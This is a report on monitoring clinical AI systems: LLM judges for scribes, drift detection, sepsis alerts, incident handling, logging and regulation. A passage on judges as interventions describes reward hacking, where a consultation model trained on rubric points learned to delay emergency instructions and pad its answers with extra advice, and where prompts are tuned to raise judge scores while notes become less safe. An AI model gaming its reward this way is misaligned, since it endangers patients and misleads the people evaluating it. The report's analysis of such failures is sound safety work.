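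This is a serious weakness because omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three published audits of AI scribes. Rewording the judge's instructions or letting it vote several times did not solve the problem. Listing the facts from the visit first and then looking for each one in the note helped. The version that found the most omissions did this in a single request. It flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission, missing nearly two-thirds of them, and also flagged 6.2% of intact notes. If one note in ten had an omission, about 40% of its flags would be right.

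A slower version that checked each fact separately found fewer omissions (24.6%) but raised fewer false alarms (2.7%). There were only 112 intact notes, so the faster version raised false alarms on about seven and the slower version on about three. Neither version could reliably detect that a fact was missing from one part of a note if it appeared in another. The lead researcher works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI, but the results are unfavorable to automated judges.

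### Re-running fixed reference cases

Stanford's hospital keeps a set of cases with clinician-approved answers for tasks it has defined in advance, such as checking whether a patient could move to another unit. It reruns these cases whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the underlying model. It also re-extracts some of the patients' data, which can reveal a change in the data feed. It adds clinicians' verdicts on live cases to the set.

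Canvas Medical, which sells health record software, tested its scribe, Hyperscribe, on 823 reference cases. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, report that the median score stayed at about 84% in the first four versions, despite changes to prompts and data formats. It rose to about 95% when the company switched to newer underlying models. An unannounced update could presumably change the score just as much, in either direction. Since a hospital may never hear about an update, it needs to run its reference cases on a schedule.

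Writing the scoring criteria and checking the cases took clinicians 919 hours. Testing each version then cost about $3,600 in computing. A fixed set of cases can only test for problems that somebody thought to include. Stanford found such tests insufficient for ChatEHR's chat window, where staff can ask anything.

### When the judge becomes part of the intervention

In a November 2026 paper on judge models, Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish between using a judge to observe a clinical system and using it to change one. If a judge's scores only appear in a report, its mistakes make the report wrong. If the scores determine which notes a doctor reviews, which drafts the software blocks or which prompt goes live, the judge becomes part of the intervention it was supposed to measure, and its mistakes can affect patients.

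Suppose a team tries 20 prompts for the scribe and keeps the one with the highest score. The criteria reward concise notes and don't cover follow-up instructions. A prompt that produces notes without the warning about chest pain loses no points and may gain some for brevity, so the scores can rise as the notes become less safe. Training the scribe on the judge's scores could have the same effect.

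Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a medical consultation model whose training reward was the sum of points for separate items of advice. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. On physicians' criteria that were not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. The study did not measure harm to patients.

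Hospitals already use models trained in this way. *CLR-voyance* (2026) describes one that was trained on scores from a rubric (a written list of criteria) and then deployed by a hospital network to help draft notes. Clinicians can accept or edit its text. Abou Mrad and colleagues found no prospective study that used independent clinical measures to compare such models trained on a judge's labels with those trained on clinicians' labels.

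A judge's failures can also go unnoticed, because doctors who review only the notes it flags never see the errors in the notes it passes. Overall agreement with clinicians can be misleading too. Suppose 5 of 100 notes are unsafe. One judge passes all 100, while another flags the five unsafe notes and five safe ones. Both agree with clinicians on 95 notes. In one evaluation of advice on children's health, judges asked for a pass-or-fail verdict passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

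Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend testing each judge-driven change against the previous version on cases not used in development. The assessors should not know which version they are rating or what score the judge gave it. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a perspective article that doesn't test whether hospitals have the resources to follow it.

### Has the system changed, or the judge?

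Suppose the scribe's average score falls from 90 to 84. The scribe may have become worse, or an update may have made the judge stricter. To find out, the hospital can keep some old notes that clinicians have rated and have the current judge score them again. The notes haven't changed, so if their scores also fall by six points, the judge has changed. Giving old recordings to the current scribe would instead test the scribe.

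In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) built an automatic version using a betting test similar to Farran's. One test follows scores for new outputs, and another follows the judge's scores for a fixed set that people have labelled. If the test on the fixed set raises an alarm first, or soon after the other test does, the program reports that the judge has changed. When Li switched the judge from one version of Google's Gemini to another, the program identified the change in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the program was right in 110 of 120 runs.

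A conventional test repeated after every new result gave false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. None of the data were clinical. If the judge and the system change together, the program reports only the change in the judge, so a team could overlook a real decline in the system.

Fixed notes can't show whether the judge works on new kinds of notes. A set from adult clinics would say little about a children's ward that started using the scribe last month. Clinicians therefore need to review fresh notes as well, without seeing the judge's verdict. The combination can separate several problems:

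| Judge's scores, old notes | Judge's scores, new notes | Clinicians' ratings, new notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Unchanged | The judge has become stricter |
| Unchanged | Lower | Lower | The scribe is doing worse, or its cases are harder |
| Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged | The judge misreads a new kind of note |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower | The scribe makes errors that the judge misses |

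Only the clinicians' review would reveal the problem in the last row, which would occur if the scribe began to leave out more emergency instructions. The sample has to include notes that the judge passed, and it has to be fairly large. If 2% of passed notes have a serious omission, a review of 50 of them would find none about 36% of the time. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest tracking disagreements between clinicians and the judge with a CUSUM chart.

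### A language model that checks sepsis scores

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports the results of a 2025 extension to COMPOSER, in which its developers used a language model to check the conventional model's output. If COMPOSER's sepsis score is above 0.75, the system raises an alert as usual. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the patient's notes for particular signs and symptoms, such as low blood pressure or a positive blood culture. It searches for each one three times and takes the majority answer.

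A separate calculator uses these findings to rank 19 possible conditions by likelihood. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The developers ran the system on live data in two San Diego emergency departments from 1 May to 15 June 2024. The analysis covered 754 visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis.

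| | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

The system apparently removed about three-quarters of the false alarms without missing more sepsis, but the figures probably overstate its performance. The analysis included only patients who scored above 0.5 at least once, so it left out any patient with sepsis whose scores stayed low. It also counted alerts unevenly. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. In live use, severe sepsis in fifth place could trigger an alert for a patient without sepsis, which the analysis would not have counted as a false alarm.

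No nurse saw the alerts, because the system ran silently. The study therefore can't show whether patients would have received better care.

The system's developers also tested a simpler version on earlier records. When the score was uncertain, this version just asked the language model whether the patient had sepsis. It caught 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the full system. Fox and colleagues similarly found that judges did better with a list of specific facts to look for than with a general question about a note.

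The language model here mainly gathers more evidence about the patient. It doesn't warn the nurse that COMPOSER is unreliable. It can also suppress an alert that COMPOSER alone would have raised at its original threshold of 0.6, so it needs monitoring too. The developers ran an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, in the university's own cloud, so no vendor could change it unannounced.

### How much of the evidence comes from real use?

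By 2026, several hospitals were monitoring language models in daily use. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's framework for both conventional and generative AI. The framework tracks whether a system runs properly, whether its output is accurate and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. By July 2026, Duke had opened Scout to more than 8,000 eligible accounts. It logs every task so that the team can re-examine answers after a model changes.

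These deployments provide good evidence about how much people use the systems, some evidence about what goes wrong, and much less about whether monitoring makes care safer. Yeh and colleagues did not establish Scout's effect on safety and lacked a complete record of incidents. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback. At Canvas Medical, the share of feedback entries that reported errors fell from 79% to 30% over three months. The company attributes the drop to its repairs, but there were only 107 entries, and some users may have stopped reporting problems.

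The best measurements of what judges miss come from constructed tests such as the one by Fox and colleagues. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a cross-industry review, concludes that there is only weak evidence that many monitoring methods work, especially for generative AI. It notes that vendors often report that customers use their tools without formally evaluating them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of clinical systems, also found little direct evidence from live monitoring, much of it from radiology.

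A hospital's strict checks may cover few of the ways people use a model. By August 2026, Duke staff had saved 752 prompts for reuse, but only two had been approved for the whole health system. Duke requires continuous automated fact-checking and audits by a judge model only for prompts at that stage. A prompt shared by up to about five people must succeed in more than 85% of at least five test cases. With exactly five cases, it must pass all of them, but a prompt that fails a fifth of the time would still pass all five about once in three attempts.

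## Who should act on an alert, and what should they do?

A system-level alert usually goes to a model manager, who may lack the authority to switch the model off. If a vendor owns the model, the manager may also have no way to repair it. Hospitals therefore need to decide in advance who does what. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends a clear plan that covers whom to notify, what to do and how the department will work during the investigation.

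### One alert from start to finish

Brady and colleagues imagine a hospital where a model that detects brain bleeds gets worse only on scans from one CT machine after a software upgrade. The details below are invented to show how staff might handle such a case.

A hospital with four CT machines uses a commercial model to flag suspected bleeds so that radiologists read those scans first. Monitoring software compares the flags with the radiologists' final reports. The model normally flags 90 of every 100 bleeds, but in the past month it flagged only 78 of 100. The standard deviation is 3, so this is four standard deviations below normal, and the software alerts the model manager.

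**Staff should confirm the data**, because the alert could be wrong. The program that extracts diagnoses from the reports may have changed, or some scans may never have reached the model. IT staff check that the model processed all 22 unflagged scans. A radiologist who hasn't seen the model's answers rereads the scans and finds a bleed in each. These checks should take a day at most, because the model is still in use.

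**Find the cause.** The model manager breaks the figures down by machine:

| Machine | Bleeds | Flagged by the model | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT 1, 2 and 3 | 75 | 68 | 91% |
| CT 4 | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The radiographers remember that an engineer upgraded CT 4 a month ago. The model manager sends the vendor the date and some example scans.

**The radiologist in charge of the service should judge the harm.** A radiologist reads every scan, so a missing flag delays a diagnosis but doesn't prevent it. Brady and colleagues note that nearly all authorised imaging models work this way, and that a model working without a radiologist would need much stronger safeguards. The department checks how long the 15 patients with unflagged bleeds on CT 4 waited. If anyone deteriorated during the wait, the hospital has to report the incident and inform the patient or family.

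The lead radiologist switches the model off for CT 4 and keeps it on for the other three machines. The model still finds 40% of the bleeds on CT 4, but flagged scans from all four machines move ahead in the queue, so a patient with an unflagged bleed may wait longer than if the hospital had no model.

The safest substitute for the model is to treat every head scan from CT 4 as if the model had flagged it. If that makes the urgent list too long, the doctors who request scans can mark the urgent ones, as they presumably did before the hospital had the model.

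When the vendor sends a repaired version, the hospital tests it on stored scans from all four machines. The test includes scans without bleeds, because a version that flagged every scan would also find all 15 missed cases. The lead radiologist approves the restart, and the model manager checks CT 4 every week for the next few months.

### Choosing between a warning, a pause and a repair

Other faults call for other responses. A sensible division of authority might look like this:

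| Response | When it fits | Who decides | What clinicians need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with a warning | The error is small and its direction is known | Clinical lead | How the output is wrong and how to allow for it |
| Restrict use | The fault affects one machine, ward or patient group | Clinical lead | Which patients the model no longer covers |
| Pause | The output could cause harm, or nobody knows the cause | Clinical lead or a senior clinician on call | That the model is off, and what to do instead |
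| Recalibrate | The ranking is still good but the risks are too high or too low | AI committee, on the developer's advice | That scores will change, and whether the threshold will too |
| Retrain | The model ranks patients badly and there are enough recent labels | AI committee, on the developer's advice | That they should treat it as a new model |
| Retire | No repair works, or clinicians no longer find the model useful | AI committee | What permanently replaces it |

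One senior clinician should be able to pause a model, because a committee might not meet for weeks. Restarting it should require more evidence than pausing it did, as well as a second person's agreement. If the model was helping patients, they lose that help during a pause, so somebody should set a date for reviewing the pause.

A substitute may be harder to arrange for a sepsis model than for a model that reads scans. A hospital could return to screening by vital signs, but nurses who have relied on a model for years may be out of practice. It would be worth rehearsing a pause in the model's use, much as hospitals rehearse for a failure of the electronic record.

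Davis and colleagues warn against retraining as the default repair. Retraining discards what the old model had learned, can fit the new data too closely, and may be no more accurate than recalibration. These problems are worse at small hospitals. A developer who does retrain has to decide how far back the data should go, so Vanderbilt's drift detector also recommends a window of recent patients.

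Davis and colleagues list several decisions for which hospitals have no agreed guidance, including what to do when no available update makes a model acceptable and whether to pause a model that has become less accurate for one group of patients. A pause would protect that group but deprive everyone else of a model that still works for them. Using the model only for the other patients might be a compromise, but the excluded group would then get no help from it, possibly for a long time.

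### What to tell the people who use the model

The American College of Surgeons updates the models in its surgical risk calculator, mentioned earlier, about twice a year. The calculator's update banner also prepares surgeons for noticeable changes in the predictions. This seems about right for a routine update, because a surgeon who sees a patient's predicted risk rise from 4% to 6% overnight might otherwise suspect a fault.

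Davis and colleagues doubt that a banner can explain an extensive revision or the return of a paused model. They call for research on how to warn users about drift, how to tell them about updates, and how much detail to give users with different levels of AI knowledge. They also want clinicians to be able to report back, because they may notice that a model is failing before the monitor detects the problem. Clinicians can also tell the developer when an accurate model has stopped being useful, which measuring accuracy would not reveal.

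In the CT example, a notice to radiologists and emergency doctors could read:

*The bleed-detection software is off for scans from CT 4. Since an upgrade on 3 March it has missed more than half of the bleeds on that machine. Treat every head scan from CT 4 as urgent until further notice. The software is working normally on CT 1, 2 and 3. We will send an update on Friday.*

The notice should appear in the scan list as well as in an email, because a doctor on a night shift may not have read the email. When the model is back in use, staff need another message with the evidence that the repair worked.

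### Keeping a record of every output

The model manager could trace the fault to CT 4 only because the hospital had recorded which machine produced each scan. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for such records, called MedLog. Each time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields: a technical header, the model version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's internal steps, the output, the eventual outcome and any feedback from users.

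The software opens the record when the model starts and adds the outcome later, so a record exists even if the model produces no output. Staff can then tell a missed bleed from a scan the model never processed.

One of the four places where researchers tried MedLog was an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. There it recorded 223,840 predictions from BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, across 212 admissions. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission. The records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, so the team stopped sending doctors alerts during that hour.

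That decision was reasonable, since doctors are usually at the bedside when a patient arrives. But the early alarms were about as common in patients who later deteriorated as in those who stayed stable, so the new policy also withheld some alerts about patients who later got worse. The records show how many alerts the policy removes, but a hospital would have to compare patients' outcomes to find out whether the policy is safe.

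MedLog also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, BEACON's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors order fewer tests when they are not worried. A doctor could therefore mistake a falling score for good news when the patient needed a new blood test. The best response might be to warn doctors that the result is old, since pausing the model would also remove its useful predictions.

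Another result from Bern shows why staff should confirm an alert before they act on it. In early February 2026, the gap between BEACON's AUCs for men and women rose to 0.31, and a CUSUM chart briefly crossed its warning limit. The gap then shrank. Noori and colleagues think the spike probably came from small numbers of patients, so pausing the model that week would probably have been a mistake.

MedLog records can identify patients and reveal how individual clinicians behave, and detailed records could help an attacker copy the model or work out whose data trained it. Hospitals can reduce these risks by storing references to the medical record instead of copies, and by keeping full detail only for a sample or after an update. They also have to assign somebody to review the records, because otherwise the records will be useful only after something else has prompted an investigation.

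### Models that a hospital can monitor but not repair

In New York, the Mount Sinai Health System used MedLog to monitor an Epic model that predicts whether patients will miss their appointments. Over eight months it logged 2.9 million predictions for 791,319 patients. The model did worst for evening appointments, where it predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss their visit and 58.5% did. Evening clinics had an unusual mix of patients. They accounted for only 0.07% of the predictions, so an overall average would have hidden the problem.

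A hospital using a closed model, whether it predicts missed appointments or sepsis, can find out exactly where the model fails and still be unable to retrain it. Davis and colleagues point out that a licence may forbid even local recalibration, and that vendors may document their training methods too poorly for a hospital to attempt a repair.

A hospital in this position can restrict the model, change the alert threshold if the product allows it, add a warning, or switch the model off, as Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model. It can also report the fault and wait for the next release. Davis and colleagues want clear guidance for that waiting period. They also want vendors to publish maintenance plans, send updates to every customer and relax their restrictions on local repair.

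Vendors have reason to restrict local repairs, but not to leave a known error in place until the next release. If 200 hospitals each adjusted a model, there would no longer be a single model whose performance the vendor could report, and a fix for one version might not work for another. A small hospital could also make the model worse by recalibrating it on too few patients. These risks are a reason to require evidence for local changes and keep a record of them.

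### Who should be responsible?

Only the vendor can repair a closed model. If ten hospitals report the same fault after the same scanner upgrade, the vendor can also warn other hospitals that use the model. The hospital is responsible for its patients' care, so it shouldn't need the vendor's permission to pause a model. A third party can check that both are doing their jobs, but it usually can't repair the model or switch it off.

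In their 2026 policy brief, Fang and colleagues argue that monitoring can't be left to individual hospitals alone, because their resources differ widely. They suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. A vendor with several AI products would designate at least one core system to enforce safety and accountability standards for all of them. Because vendors are reluctant to reveal how their models work, an independent body might oversee the monitoring. For radiology, Fang and colleagues propose the American College of Radiology, which accredits imaging departments and has begun to develop an accreditation process for AI.

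The proposal would help hospitals that can't currently get the data they need, but how much it helped would depend on what "enable" means. A vendor might comply by letting hospitals download a spreadsheet of outputs, which would be of little use to a hospital with nobody to analyse it. A stronger rule would also require vendors to investigate reported faults by a deadline and tell other customers what they found. If one system is designated as the core, a fault in it could disable monitoring for every product at once. Fang and colleagues designed a monitor of this kind, so they are not neutral about whether monitoring should be compulsory.

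Hospitals can ask for most of this in the purchase contract without waiting for legislation. The terms can include notice before updates, access to the model's inputs and outputs, permission to change thresholds, a deadline for repairs, and lower fees while a faulty model is off. A large hospital group is more likely to get such terms than a small hospital, which is one reason to want a general rule.

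### Can software repair the model automatically?

*ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) is a prototype that monitors image-reading models and retrains them when they get worse. A language model coordinates three other agents, which run programs for training, comparison and repair. The user gives instructions in ordinary language. If any of several performance measures falls by more than 5%, ReclAIm trains the model further on new labelled images (fine-tuning). The system can wait for the user's approval or carry out the whole process by itself.

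The researchers tested ReclAIm on 18 models trained on five public collections of scans and X-rays. ReclAIm detected a decline in eight of the models and fine-tuned those eight. One model for detecting COVID-19 on CT scans had recognised 92% of one class of image in the original test but only 17.5% in the new images. Fine-tuning brought its results close to the original ones, but another model improved only slightly.

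This shows that the software can carry out the steps, but it is weak evidence that ReclAIm can repair drift. Only one of the five collections separated older images from newer ones, and it supplied two of the eight fine-tuned models. In the other four, the researchers divided the images at random, so the six "declines" there could not have come from a change over time. Tzanis and Klontzas say these experiments mainly test the workflow and differences due to sampling. A hospital that retrained a model after every such difference would often be reacting to chance.

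Automatic repair could also do harm in ways the study didn't test. A model fine-tuned on images from a new scanner may get worse on images from the old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. ReclAIm includes a technique meant to limit this, but the researchers didn't measure whether it worked. Retraining on wrong labels would teach the model to repeat those errors. And if a model's warnings have helped prevent bad outcomes, retraining on the resulting data could teach it to stop warning.

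Fine-tuning took an average of five minutes per model, so computing time is hardly an obstacle. Checking that the new version is safe takes longer, and ReclAIm provides little support for this. ReclAIm needs labels that hospitals often lack, treats several images from one patient as if they were independent, and doesn't yet link its versions to the models in use. Tzanis and Klontzas say that people should still approve updates. A cautious hospital could use such a system to prepare a proposed update, then test that update like any other new version.

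### What the law requires in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will require both vendors and hospitals to monitor high-risk AI, but the main rules don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which it updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from these dates:

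| Type of system | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers, usually the vendors, to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to monitor the system according to its instructions. If deployers have reason to believe that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, refers healthcare organisations to Article 26.

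Many existing models may be exempt from these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities, which could matter for public hospitals. If retraining counts as a significant change, a vendor could have a reason not to retrain an old model even when it needs repair.

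In the meantime, medical device law already requires manufacturers to keep checking their products in use. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* describes this post-market surveillance as a core obligation. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), the political deal behind the Omnibus provided for limiting the AI Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones, but left the details to later measures.

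### The United States and Britain

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The request imposes no duties. FDA guidance allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking a new authorisation for each one. Such plans could speed up repairs, but *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them documented for only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024.

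Dolin and colleagues report that 9% of AI tools have a surveillance plan, citing a 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and others of the FDA's public documents for 692 devices. The review found that 62 of the documents, or 9.0%, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, which is slightly different from a plan. A manufacturer can have a monitoring plan without running such a study, or without mentioning the plan in a public document, so the figure is better evidence of how little the public can find out than of how many manufacturers monitor their products.

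Reports of harm don't fill the gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information was missing, vague or wrong, and the database had no record of important risks such as unrepresentative training data. A form designed for reporting equipment faults, such as a broken pump, has no obvious place to report that a model has slowly become less accurate.

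Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has more specific guidance on what manufacturers should report. Brady and colleagues quote one of its examples, a failure to identify brain-scan findings related to acute stroke. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which it and companies work out how device rules should apply to new kinds of AI. The pilot included FAMOS, the monitoring service that Luis and colleagues tested at two NHS trusts. The programme can inform future rules, but taking part doesn't mean a product is approved.

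### Is the alerting system itself a medical device?

The Medical Device Regulation (European Union, 2026) counts accessories as "devices", so it can cover software that doesn't diagnose anyone. An accessory is, roughly, something its manufacturer intends people to use with a particular medical device to help that device do its job. Whether the regulation covers an ancillary alerting system therefore depends on what its maker says the system is for.

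A monitor that warns a radiologist to doubt one patient's brain scan result would probably count as a device or an accessory, since it is meant to influence a diagnosis. A dashboard that shows a model manager a month's missing data is closer to quality control and more likely to fall outside the device rules. A check built into the clinical model, like COMPOSER's, would normally be part of that product. These are only likely classifications, and a hospital or company would need a regulator's advice on a real system.

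A similar question arises under the AI Act, which can apply to AI used as a "safety component" of a medical device. Under the deal that Mondaq describes, AI that only assists users is not automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger health. The monitor only assists radiologists, but its failure could be dangerous if they have come to rely on its warnings.

Strict rules for ancillary systems would give hospitals better evidence that the alerts work, but they could also make monitoring too expensive for small hospitals. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking for more evidence from systems that influence individual patients' care than from those that only prompt staff to investigate.
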